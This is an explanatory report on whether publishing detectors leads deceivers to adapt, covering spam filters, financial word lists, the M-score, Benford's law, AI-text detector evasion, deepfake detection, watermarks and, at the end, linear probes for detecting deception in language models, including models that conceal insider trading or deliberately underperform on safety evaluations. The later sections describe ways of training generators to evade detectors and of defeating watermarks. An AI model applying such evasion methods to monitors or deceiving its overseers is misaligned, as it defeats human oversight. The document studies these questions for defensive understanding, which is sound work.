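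Graham predicted in 2003 that rewriting spam would take AI, which spammers now have. A language model can turn a crude sales pitch into an ordinary-sounding message in seconds and write a different version for every recipient. This weakens filters that look for suspicious words or repeated text. Spammers no longer need to add nine innocent words to a message if they can easily replace the two suspicious ones.

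AI helps him less with the rest of the filter. He still needs a domain or a hacked account, and recipients can still report him. If he wants them to visit a website, the message needs a link, which Graham considered the hardest part for a spammer to change. Gmail's sender requirements also don't depend on how well a message is written, and Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that Gmail began enforcing them more strictly in November 2025, including by permanently rejecting some messages that break them.

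Before this change, Google said Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Even at that rate, up to 15 million a day could get through. Google can count only the unwanted messages it knows about, and a 2023 figure is a poor guide to spam written by 2026 models.

The greater danger may come from scammers who no longer need to send in bulk. Writing a convincing personal letter to each of 50 company accountants used to take days, and a language model can now do most of that work. Letters sent from a real supplier's hacked account will pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and the account will have a good reputation. Fifty letters may also produce too few complaints for a provider to notice before somebody pays. An accountant can still protect the company by calling the supplier on a number she already has, because controlling the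 email account doesn't let the scammer answer that phone.

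## Do companies and fraudsters change their behavior when a detector is published?

The evidence from spam could not show whether spammers reacted to published rules or only to having their mail blocked. Company reports allow a better test because researchers know when a widely used list of warning words came out and can estimate which companies had the most reason to care about it.

Loughran and McDonald, two finance professors at the University of Notre Dame, published the list in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability* (2011). It contains 2,337 words that usually mean bad news in a financial document, such as "misstatement", "litigation" and "felony". A program can score the tone of a report by counting these words and dividing by the report's length.

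Earlier researchers often used a Harvard list of negative words made for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald checked it against 50,115 annual reports and found that 73.8% of the words it picked out were not normally negative in finance. Many were words like "tax", "cost" and "liability". Companies that used more words from their new list tended to have lower stock returns in the days after filing, but there was no such pattern for words from the Harvard list.

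Banks and hedge funds built the new list into software that scans reports as soon as they appear. The list measures tone and can't be used to check whether a statement is true. But investors use it to find bad news that managers might prefer to play down, so managers have a reason to study it.

### Companies with machine readers

*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used American annual and quarterly reports filed between 2004 and 2016 to test whether companies started avoiding the listed words.

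To gauge which companies expected software to read their reports, Cao and colleagues used the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) records of who downloaded the reports from its website. They counted a downloader as a machine if it was a known web crawler or if its internet address downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day. Machine downloads grew from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. The investment firms with the most machine downloads were Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, two hedge funds known for computerized trading.

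To estimate how many machine readers a company could expect when it wrote a new report, the team averaged the machine downloads of that company's reports over the previous year.

The Harvard list served as the comparison. Companies that had become more cheerful in general should have used fewer words from both lists, but companies writing for software that used the new list had no reason to avoid words that only the Harvard list treats as negative.

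After 2011, companies whose reports had more machine downloads cut back on the new list's words but not on the Harvard list's. Having nearly six times as many machine downloads (one standard deviation more) was associated with a further fall of about 0.1 listed words per 100 words, beyond any difference that existed before 2011. That is about 6% of the average, which was 1.63 per 100. A 30,000-word report would have about 460 listed words instead of 490.

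In one version of the analysis, companies with more machine readers even increased their use of Harvard words. Cao and colleagues suggested that managers were replacing listed words with synonyms that the new list left out. The gap between the two word counts moved in parallel at the companies with the most and the fewest machine readers before 2011 and diverged only afterward.

People who write company reports have described choosing their words with language-analysis software in mind. According to the business news site Quartz, a Canadian insurance company used IBM's Watson software to check the tone of its language, and sophisticated companies replace words on the software's lists with synonyms that aren't listed. T-Mobile's investor relations team changed as few words as possible from one quarter to the next because it knew that some programs check for changes.

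The companies' incentives fit this account too. The shift away from listed words was about 40% smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where playing down bad news is more dangerous. It was larger among companies about to raise money from outside investors, though that difference could more easily be due to chance.

### Could something else explain the break?

Loughran and McDonald's paper had been available online since 2009, so 2011 is only an approximate starting date. This probably matters little, because other researchers had cited the paper only ten times before then.

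A bigger concern is an SEC rule, phased in between 2009 and 2011, that required companies to file financial statements in a machine-readable format. The rule may have made managers think more about software reading their filings in general. But it gave them no reason to avoid "misstatement" while still using negative words that the new list left out.

The recovery from the financial crisis could also have left companies with less bad news to report. The words whose use fell most included "restructuring", "restatement" and "declined", which companies use less when business improves. Each of the ten words with the largest drops appeared only 0.15 to 0.35 fewer times per report, and the comparison between 2004–2010 and 2012–2016 doesn't adjust for the economy.

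The main result is harder to attribute to the recovery because it compares companies within the same year. It also remained when Cao and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced CEO departures. The recovery could explain it only if companies with many machine readers had recovered more than others in a way these controls missed.

Cao and colleagues looked for a similar break in 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that takes each word's context into account. This time they measured the share of negative sentences in the section where managers discuss the company's results. The SEC had stopped publishing download records in 2017, so the team estimated machine readership from a company's shareholders. One measure was the share of its stock owned by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. The other was the supply of people with information technology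 degrees in the states where its investors were headquartered.

Companies with more AI-equipped investors used fewer negative sentences after BERT came out, by either measure. This makes the 2011 result less likely to be a coincidence, but it is weaker evidence. The data ended in 2019, only one year after the release year. BERT also came without a list of words to avoid. To learn which sentences it would count as negative, a company had to train it on labeled examples or get a version someone else had trained, then run its drafts through it. Few companies are likely to have done that by 2019.

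### Gloomy words and false statements

A company can avoid negative words without lying. If it replaces "sales declined by 8%" with "sales were 8% lower than last year", a reader learns the same fact, but a program that counts negative words rates the sentence as more positive. Cao and colleagues did not measure whether investors ended up believing anything false.

Some of these changes may make the software more accurate. Because "late" is on the list, the program wrongly counts it as bad news when a drug company writes about "late" stages of a disease. If the company rewords the sentence, the program makes one fewer mistake. Honest newsletter senders do the same when they look up which SpamAssassin rules they have triggered and change their emails to avoid them.

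The study is therefore good evidence that organizations read published detectors and adjust to them, but much weaker evidence that publication helped anyone deceive.

### Did the word list stop working?

If managers had made the listed words uninformative, the list should have become worse at identifying bad news. Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024) studied how the listed words changed between 1997 and 2018 in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*.

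For each year, they trained a model that places words used in similar contexts close together. They scored a word as strongly negative if it was close to the other negative words and far from the positive ones. Over time, the listed negative words became less negative in annual reports than in news articles or in managers' answers to questions on conference calls. This is what one would expect if managers were choosing their words strategically, because they have weeks to polish an annual report but only seconds to answer a question. The share of sentences that combined positive and negative words also roughly doubled, which suggests that managers were softening bad news with good.

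It is less clear that publishing the list caused this. Zheng and colleagues found that the words were less negative after 2011 than before, but they found the same when they split the data at 2002, the year a new law tightened the rules on company reporting. A steady decline from 1997 to 2018 would produce both results, even if neither the list nor the law had any effect.

They also found that annual reports contained 85% more listed negative words, relative to their length, in 2018 than in 1997. This finding and that of Cao and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because companies in general could have used more negative words while those with many machine readers increased their use less. Part of the rise may come from the risk sections that American regulators began requiring in 2005.

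In reports up to 2008, more of the list's negative words went with lower stock returns in the four days after filing. When Zheng and colleagues extended the data to 2018, that relationship was no longer statistically significant. They note that Frankel, Jennings and Lee (2022), in *Disclosure Sentiment*, found the same change in data up to 2019.

A weaker relationship can have any of the same three causes as a decline in other detectors: an inflated first estimate, a change in the material, or adaptation. Finance has an unusually good example of how to separate the first cause from the effects of publication. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 company characteristics that researchers had reported as predictors of stock returns. For each, they compared the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of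 its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

Returns from trading on these predictors were 26% lower in the middle period than in the original studies, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that originally earned 10% a year would on average have earned 7.4% in the middle period and 4.2% after publication. McLean and Pontiff treated the first drop as an upper limit on the effect of inflated estimates, since publication can hardly explain it. They attributed the further drop to investors who had learned about the predictors from the research.

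This method doesn't work well for the word list because Loughran and McDonald's data ended in 2008 and their paper was online in 2009, which leaves almost no middle period.

McLean and Pontiff's result also shows that a published predictor can stop making money because truth-seekers use it. If many investors sell a stock as soon as they see a warning sign, the price already reflects the warning, and investors who see it later gain nothing from it. Cao and colleagues found that the word list predicted returns less well after 2011, but acknowledged that this might be an ordinary result of publication rather than a sign that companies had learned to manipulate their tone.

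Company earnings are a better test because they don't depend on how quickly investors trade. Zheng and colleagues found that companies that used more of the listed negative words still tended to have lower earnings the following year, so the words continued to carry some information about real trouble. But the analysis pooled all the years from 1997 to 2018, so strong results from the early years could hide weaker ones later.

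Researchers can also update detectors. Zheng and colleagues ranked the listed words by how negative they had been in each year and kept only the top third. This shorter list was still related to stock returns, and it predicted accounting fraud in the following year, which the full list did not. A one-standard-deviation increase in these words was associated with 20% higher odds of fraud. But fraud appeared in only 188 of 63,508 annual observations, so a typical company's chance would rise from about 0.30% to 0.36%. Frankel and colleagues used machine learning instead of a fixed list and found that it explained market reactions significantly better.

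### A formula for suspicious accounts

Other detectors look for fraud in the numbers. Messod Daniel Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, published one of the best known, the M-score, in 1999. It combines eight figures from a company's accounts, as Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, sets out:

M = −4.840 + 0.920R + 0.528G + 0.404Q + 0.892S + 0.115D − 0.172E + 4.679A − 0.327L

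R compares how long customers take to pay this year with last year. G, Q, S, D, E and L make the same comparison for gross margins, asset quality, sales, depreciation, overhead costs and debt. For all seven, a value of 1 means no change. A is the profit the company has recorded but not yet received in cash, divided by its total assets. A score above −1.78 marks the company as a likely manipulator.

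A company with no changes and no such unpaid profit scores −2.48. Now suppose its managers invent sales. The imaginary customers never pay, so the average collection time rises by 50%, which adds 0.46 to the score. The unpaid profit reaches 8% of assets, which adds 0.37. The score is now −1.65, so the formula flags the company.

Beneish lists several frauds that the M-score flagged long after he published it. It flagged the German payments company Wirecard and the Chinese drug company Kangmei based on their 2017 accounts, and the Indian software company Satyam based on its 2006 and 2007 accounts. Satyam's 2008 accounts, the last before the fraud became public, scored just under the cutoff. The M-score missed the American telecom company WorldCom in 2001 and the British builder Carillion in 2016.

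These cases show that publication did not make the formula useless, but they can't show how often it works, because its inventor picked them. *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* (Beneish, Lee and Nichols, 2013) provides more systematic evidence. Companies with high M-scores went on to earn lower stock returns in data that had not been used to build the model. This held for both large and small companies and across several other groupings.

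Most of the companies that such models flag are honest. In an example from an article from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, 60 of 10,000 public companies are committing fraud. Models newer than the M-score would catch 42 of the 60 but also flag 3,976 honest companies, so only about 1% of the flags would be right. The M-score catches little more than half as many frauds as the newer models, but it flags far fewer honest companies.

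Beneish and Vorst (2021), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, compared seven models and found that even the best ones flagged more than 100 honest companies for each fraud they caught. Beneish estimates that catching a fraud saves an auditor $156 million on average and a false alarm costs $1.2 million, so one catch is worth about 130 false alarms. A model that catches 70% of frauds and flags 40% of honest companies produces about 250 false alarms per catch, so auditors would lose money by acting on it.

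Beneish and Vorst concluded that all seven models were too expensive for auditors, but that the M-score was still worth using for investors, who can avoid a suspicious stock. Beneish invented the M-score, so independent confirmation would be valuable. He has said that it would classify about 83% of companies correctly, but overall accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is so rare.

### Have manipulators learned to beat the formula?

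Companies and fraudsters have had ample opportunity to adapt to the M-score. Courses for financial analysts and fraud examiners teach it, and Indiana University hosts a free online calculator. A finance director can enter draft accounts and see the score before publishing them.

In the example above, the managers could invent fewer sales. If collection time rose by only 30%, the score would be −1.83 even with the same unpaid profit, and the company would pass. Tax authorities keep their rules for selecting audits secret partly to prevent this kind of calculation. But because the managers have to commit a smaller fraud to pass, a published cutoff can give investors some protection even when it catches nobody.

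The managers could also pretend that the imaginary customers had paid. This keeps collection time and unpaid profit from rising suspiciously, but the accounts must then show cash that doesn't exist, and an auditor can check the balance with the bank. Wirecard's fraud collapsed in 2020 when its auditor could not confirm €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts.

We can't tell from the available evidence how many manipulators have done any of this. A researcher could check whether the M-score flags a smaller share of known frauds today than it did in the 1990s, but that would leave out the frauds nobody discovered. If a company keeps its score low and is never caught, researchers will count it as an honest company that the formula correctly cleared, even though the formula missed a fraud. If investigators also use the M-score to decide whom to investigate, the frauds they find will tend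 to have high scores. Both problems make the formula look more resistant to adaptation than it is.

A better study would look for companies bunched just below the −1.78 cutoff. If managers were trying to stay below it, more companies should score slightly below it than slightly above it, beyond what the overall distribution of scores would predict. Researchers could run this test without knowing which companies are fraudulent, although some of the bunching could come from honest companies that want to avoid suspicion.

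### Numbers that look natural

Investigators also use Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of real figures. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30.1% should begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9. Low first digits are more common partly because a steadily growing figure keeps them longer. A company with $100 million in sales has to double them before the first digit changes from 1 to 2, but a company with $900 million needs 11% more to reach $1 billion.

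People who invent numbers may use larger first digits too often, so auditors can use an unusual pattern to decide where to look. The pattern alone is weak evidence of fraud, because honest figures can also depart from Benford's law. If a shop sells most of its products for $9.99, many of its receipt totals will begin with 9.

Anyone who knows Benford's law can make up numbers that follow it, since a spreadsheet can generate thousands with the right first digits. A company that inflates every figure by the same percentage doesn't need to make up numbers this way, because figures that followed the law before will still follow it.

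Imitation is riskier when the fraudster needs particular amounts. Suppose an employee submits fake invoices, and any invoice of $5,000 or more needs a second signature. She would prefer amounts between $4,000 and $4,999, but then they would all begin with 4. If she spreads them between $500 and $5,000 so that the first digits follow Benford's law, her average invoice falls from about $4,500 to about $1,950. She has to submit more than twice as many invoices to steal the same amount, and each one is another chance for somebody to question the purchase.

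A fraudster who submits only 20 fake invoices among 10,000 real ones can ignore Benford's law, because the fakes will hardly change the overall pattern of digits. An auditor who checks each employee or supplier separately has a better chance of noticing them. Publishing Benford's law helps fraudsters less than it seems to, as long as the auditor doesn't also reveal how he will divide up the data.

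### Thieves who learn from declined payments

Banks generally keep the details of their payment fraud detectors secret, but thieves can learn about them anyway. Someone with a batch of stolen card numbers can try a small purchase on each, then a larger one, and see which payments the bank declines. Spammers test filters in a similar way by sending trial messages, but a declined payment may lead the bank to block the card, so the thief can lose a card number he paid for.

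Banks also learn about fraud more slowly than email providers learn about spam. Users can report spam within minutes, but a cardholder may not notice a false charge until the monthly statement arrives. Until then, the bank's records may list the theft as an ordinary purchase. A thief who finds a pattern that works can use it for weeks before the bank has enough confirmed cases to retrain its detector.

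Before approving an online purchase, many banks now send a one-time code to the customer's phone. This check doesn't depend on secrecy, because a thief who knows how it works still can't complete the purchase with only a stolen card number. Some thieves therefore call the customer, pretend to be the bank and ask for the code. Others persuade the customer to make the transfer himself. The payment then comes from the customer's usual phone with a valid code, and the only false statement was made in a conversation that the bank's detector had no access to.

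## Can makers of fake text and video train against public detectors?

Makers of fake text or video can train a generator on a detector's scores. The generator produces samples, the detector scores them, and the training adjusts the generator to produce more of whatever passed. Afterward, its output tends to pass without further testing, whereas a spammer has to test each new message and a thief each stolen card number. Developers can use this procedure with any detector that returns a score, including one that reads an AI model's internal activity.

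Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train an image generator and a detector together. The detector learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.

Detectors of AI-written text check whether a machine wrote something, not whether it is true. They help against deception when people pass off AI-written text as human writing, for example when a student submits an AI-written essay or a company posts invented customer reviews.

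### Training a language model to pass as human

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2, a small language model that anyone can download, to evade detection. The model wrote two versions of each passage, a detector scored both, and the training moved the model toward the version scored as more human. A penalty kept the model's behavior close to the original.

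The team used six public detectors and four commercial ones. Two of the public detectors were classifiers that OpenAI had trained to recognize text from GPT-2, an early language model. The other four public ones measured how predictable a text was to a language model, since machine-written text tends to use more predictable words than human writing does.

This table shows the results of training Llama-2 against the larger of the two OpenAI classifiers. A score of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates human and machine text perfectly. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate machine text as more human than human text.

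| Detector | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, larger (the target) | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI, smaller | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Log probability | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Log rank | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Originality.ai (commercial) | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Winston AI (commercial) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Sapling (commercial) | 0.75 | 0.76 |

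The evasion worked best on other detectors that were built like the target. Originality.ai, whose score fell the most, uses a similar kind of classifier. Four of the other detectors did no worse than before. The paper reports an average drop of 0.15 for the commercial detectors, but the scores in its table give an average drop of about 0.08, mostly from Originality.ai.

With one exception, training against a detector that was hard to fool also worked better for evading the other public detectors. If this is generally true, publishing a very good detector could make other detectors easier to evade too, but the evidence comes from only five detectors.

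The training did little damage to the writing. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 52% of the time, though human judges slightly preferred the original's. A weaker penalty lowered the target detector's score to 0.28, but GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text only 41% of the time. Under an equally weak penalty, a model trained against GPTZero wrote an abstract about brain scans that turned into a story about lost British battalions in Singapore.

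Evasion was also cheap. Fewer than 10,000 scores were enough, and for the commercial detectors these typically cost less than $150.

In a test meant to resemble a classroom, the team trained another small model to write stories that would get past Originality.ai. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of human stories, the detector caught 89% of the model's stories before training, 32% after one round and 23% after two. A flag would still have multiplied the odds that a machine wrote the story by 23, so it remained strong evidence. The main damage was that the detector missed about three quarters of the model's stories after two rounds.

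Nicks and colleagues concluded that reliable detection may be impossible in practice and advised people to stop using these detectors. That goes further than their experiments support, because the team never retrained the detectors on the new text. Retraining restored the spam filters in Lowd and Meek's experiment.

More recent attacks have worked more widely against detectors they weren't trained on. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a model to rewrite AI text to pass two public detectors, then tested it on those and two others. The average score of the four fell from 0.79 to 0.43. With cutoffs that flagged 1% of human texts, the two detectors not used in training caught 0.2% and 8.9% of the rewritten texts. All four were public research detectors, and one dated from the GPT-2 era, so the results are weak evidence of how the best commercial products would perform.

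*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a contest entry, a model trained against a detector from an earlier round. The model could reach high evasion rates by using simpler language, without elaborately imitating human writing.

### A style that survived the training

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, found that training against detectors did not remove the stylistic traits of machine writing. Their detector, StyleDetect, uses software trained to recognize when two texts have the same human author, whatever the subject. It measures how similar a new text's style is to that of 100 examples of machine writing.

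Researchers trained three language models to evade Fast-DetectGPT, a public detector that measures how predictable a text is. Fast-DetectGPT's average score fell from 0.65 to 0.35, but the score of another detector, StyleDetect, fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. StyleDetect's score was still 0.96 even when the models were trained directly against it.

StyleDetect had an advantage because its 100 examples came from the models that the team was about to train, while Fast-DetectGPT had no examples. To see how much this mattered, the team gave the same examples to a detector that compared meaning instead of style. That detector scored only 0.67 before the training, so the examples alone can't explain StyleDetect's success. The team's explanation is that human writing has no single style, so a model that learns to look less like a machine still doesn't write like any particular person.

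The team used that explanation to build a better attack, a rewriting program that imitated a specific author from 16 writing samples and was trained to avoid detection. On single documents, it evaded every detector they tried, including StyleDetect. Rivera Soto and colleagues therefore don't claim that style is a lasting defense.

The detectors regained accuracy when they averaged their scores over several texts from the same source. Five Reddit comments were enough to expose a model trained against Fast-DetectGPT, while the new program stayed undetected with up to 50. The new program had not been trained on blog posts, and five of those were enough to detect it.

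Averaging helps because chance differences between texts cancel out while a consistent difference remains. Suppose machine texts score 0.3 standard deviations higher than human ones on average. A randomly chosen machine text would then outscore a randomly chosen human text 58% of the time. If the detector averages the scores of 25 independent texts from each source, the gap grows to 1.5 standard deviations, and the machine average would be higher 86% of the time.

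Teachers and review sites often have many texts from the same person, so they could use this method. It works best against someone who uses AI for everything. A student who cheats on one essay out of 25 would barely change the average.

### Evasion without the detector

Keeping a detector secret may not prevent evasion. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about 7,000 pairs of texts, each with a human and a machine version written under the same title. This form of the experiment trained the models to favor the human version and used no detector.

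The team then tested text from the trained Llama model on public detectors, with cutoffs that flagged 5% of human texts. MAGE caught 99.7% of the model's texts before training and 5.7% afterward. RADAR's detection rate fell from 99.5% to 76%. It may have fallen less because RADAR's developers had trained it against a program that rewrote text to fool it.

Keeping MAGE secret would not have stopped the model from evading it, because the model learned from ordinary human writing. A deceiver could still have used a public detector to check whether the training had worked.

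Some models pass as human without being trained to evade detectors. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found that the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram rate text from base models as far more human than text from versions that follow instructions. A base model has learned only to continue a text, and companies train it further to make an assistant. The detectors may partly be recognizing patterns that models learn in this later training.

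Newer models can also defeat old detectors by accident. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, asked two 2026 models to rewrite 38 passages from American government agencies in stereotypical AI prose, with plenty of hedging and sentences that began with "Furthermore". Two well-known public detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, scored 0.37 and 0.39, which means they tended to rate the rewritten passages as more human than the originals.

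### Commercial detectors against rewriting services

Students who want to hide their use of AI can use a rewriting service, often called a humanizer, that promises to make AI text pass as human. Most of these students don't train a model themselves.

Without such rewriting, the best commercial detectors work very well. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on text from three recent models, and both caught all of it. They also flagged none of 200 human texts. A false positive rate as high as about 1.5% could still produce that result.

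Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, had four AI models write passages to match 1,992 human ones, from restaurant reviews to novels. They ran the AI passages through a rewriting service called StealthGPT and tested three commercial detectors on the results. Pangram still detected nearly all of them, while GPTZero missed more than half in most categories.

A year later, Pangram did far worse against another service, Undetectable AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite the abstracts of 642 academic papers or write new ones from the articles, then ran the results through the service. Pangram had reported in August 2025 that it caught 90.3% of text from Undetectable AI.

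| Test | Rewriting service | Detector | AI texts missed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | StealthGPT | Pangram | 0–5% |
| Jabarian and Imas | StealthGPT | Originality.ai | 2–21% |
| Jabarian and Imas | StealthGPT | GPTZero | 26–77% |
| Pangram | Undetectable AI | Pangram | 9.7% |
| Karr and colleagues | Undetectable AI | Pangram | 96.6–98.5% |
| Karr and colleagues | Undetectable AI | GPTZero | 96% |

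Pangram's rise from 9.7% to over 96% could reflect a service learning to beat a detector, but it could also reflect other differences between the tests. The company chose the texts for its own test, while Karr and colleagues used academic abstracts and the service's settings for doctoral-level articles.

Undetectable AI also did badly in another recent comparison. Wang and colleagues analyzed the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, which ran essays, emails, news articles and other AI texts through 11 rewriting services and scored them with seven commercial detectors. On a scale where 1 means certainly human, Undetectable AI's texts averaged 0.13, the lowest of any service. The detectors' developers may have trained them to recognize its output by then, or it may do better on abstracts than on other kinds of text.

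The rewriting services are probably ahead of the detectors overall. Nine of the 11 averaged at least 0.60 on the leaderboard, and the best reached 0.96. Someone who can choose among services has a good chance of finding one that works, although one of the seven detectors could still catch most of the text from a service with a high average. The lead may also change often. Jabarian and Imas expected a continuing arms race and recommended regular public audits of detectors.

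Detector companies can use the same kind of training to defend themselves. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), all on Pangram's staff, added rewritten text to their detector's training data. They then trained a model to evade the detector and reported that the detector withstood the attack. But Karr and colleagues' results with a later version of Pangram show that even if a detector withstands its own developers' attack, it may still fail against a commercial service.

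### What rewriting does to facts and honest writers

Rewriting services often change content as well as style. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, each of the 11 services altered or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any. Many of the altered quotations were sample phrases, but even with quotations excluded, 10 of the services changed a number or name in at least a fifth of the relevant texts. Services that evaded detectors better did not clearly make more of these changes.

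The rewrites can also add falsehoods. Jabarian and Imas reproduce an AI passage about respectful language for people of short stature. StealthGPT's rewrite added a 2017 recommendation from "The Council of Mayo Clinic".

These errors hardly matter to someone selling fake reviews. They matter more to a student who wants a good grade, and most to an honest writer who uses a rewriting service because he fears a false accusation.

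That fear is reasonable for anyone who uses AI to edit. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of abstracts that people had written, a use of AI that some schools and journals allow. Pangram flagged 80% of the recent abstracts after this editing, but only 3.4% of AI texts that had gone through Undetectable AI. If a teacher knew that an essay came from one of these two groups, a flag would multiply the odds that the student had written it and used AI only to edit by about 24.

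The editing went beyond fixing grammar, so a school might reasonably object to it. But Pangram also flagged 15% of the recent abstracts in their published form, with rates of 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Some of these flags were probably correct, because the researchers had used AI. Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

### Fake images and video

Detectors of fake video can lose much of their accuracy even when nobody is trying to beat them. Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge ended in 2020. It drew more than 2,000 participants, and the best entry correctly classified 82.56% of the videos in a public collection, according to VentureBeat.

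Facebook chose the winners by testing entries on a hidden collection of more than 10,000 videos. Engadget reported that the company had altered the frame rate, changed the quality or added overlays in some of them. Meta, as the company is now called, says the best entry was 65.18% accurate on these videos. That entry had ranked fourth on the public collection, and the runner-up had ranked 37th.

No forger had studied the entries, so the 17-point gap between the best scores on the public and hidden videos can't be due to forgers adapting. The hidden videos were different, and many contestants had probably fitted their detectors too closely to the public ones.

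A year later, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong did test deliberate evasion in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (2021). Their detectors were 94% to 99% accurate when nobody was trying to evade them. But a little random noise could keep the software from finding the face it needed to examine, and detectors trained on fakes made by one method failed on fakes made by others.

Detectors still perform worse in real use than in laboratory tests. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a study in which open-source detectors lost about half of their score on the usual scale when tested on fakes shared on social media in 2024. A drop that large would reduce a nearly perfect detector to guessing. No commercial detector in the study reached 90% accuracy, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that their results were well below what vendors advertised.

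Detectors also perform poorly on videos from newer generators. *DF26* (2026) tested detectors on videos from current open and commercial generators, including ones available in March 2026. Most detectors that had done well on an older collection did worse on the new one.

These studies can't show how much of the problem comes from publishing detectors. Developers want their generators to produce realistic pictures, and removing visible flaws also removes some of the signs that detectors use. *RealGen* (2025), for example, describes an image generator that its developers trained on the scores of two existing detectors to make its pictures more realistic. So a published detector can lose accuracy because honest developers use it to improve their products.

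### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that a developer deliberately puts into a model's output, so making the model more realistic doesn't remove it the way it might remove an accidental flaw.

A well-known method for text, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two parts before each word. In a simple version, the parts are equal and the model slightly favors one of them. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the favored words. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 of them, and the chance of it containing 130 or more by accident is less than 1 in 50,000.

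Rewriting the text weakens this evidence. If someone replaces half the words without knowing the key, at least half of the 30 extra favored words will disappear on average, leaving about 115 favored words. Roughly one in 50 ordinary texts would have that many, so a school that checked thousands of essays would have to ignore the signal or accuse many honest students.

Publishing a detector that looks for accidental flaws in fake text or video shows developers which flaws to fix, and fixing them often improves their product. Publishing how a watermark works does much less harm as long as the key stays secret. But if anyone can submit texts to the watermark detector, a deceiver can keep rewording a text until the detector no longer finds the watermark. If the key leaks, he can also add the watermark to someone else's genuine writing to make it look fake.

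A watermark is easier to defeat than an email signature, because someone hiding AI text only has to damage the watermark, whereas a scammer has to forge the signature. As Nicks and colleagues point out, watermarking also fails if even one strong model without a watermark is freely available, because people who want to deceive will use that model.

A company can also store everything its model writes and check whether a suspicious text has the same meaning as any of it. Ranganath and Ramesh note that this can help against rewriting. The method can be public, since rewording a text doesn't change the company's copy. But it works only for that company's models, and the company would have to store text that its users may want to keep private.

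## Does training an AI model against a lie detector make it honest?

Training a text generator against a detector can teach it to pass as human. A developer might train an AI assistant against a lie detector for a better reason, to stop it from lying. But this training rewards any answer the detector doesn't flag, so the assistant can earn the reward by telling the truth or by telling lies the detector misses.

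### How a probe detects lies

A language model processes text in dozens of successive layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations from one layer and estimates whether the model is being deceptive. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, as a simple spam filter adds up the weights of words.

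Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a method for training a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Researchers give a model the same simple factual statement twice, for example about blue whales, telling it first to pretend to be an honest person and then to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the activations from the end of the statement, so the probe can't just learn to check whether the statement is true.

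The method worked well on models that nobody had trained to evade it. In tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, the probe scored above 0.96 out of 1, where guessing would score 0.5. Cundy and Gleave (2025) report in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones.

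The probe did much worse on a wider range of lies. Natarajan and colleagues tried it on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and it scored 0.689 on average. On one dataset, in which models were under pressure to lie, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. In one case, it flagged as deceptive a truthful answer about software problems in the 737 MAX, which the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a probe can be almost perfect on the kind of lies it was trained on but still do poorly on others.

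A probe's accuracy also depends on the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and Yoo (2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but were more than 90% accurate on the best of the larger ones.

### An experiment with 65,000 pairs of answers

AI companies train assistants partly on people's ratings, and a rater who doesn't notice a lie may prefer it to the truth. Expert reviewers would notice more lies, but having them check every answer would cost too much. Cundy and Gleave studied a compromise in which experts check a small sample, the developer trains a probe on it, and the probe picks out more answers for the experts to check.

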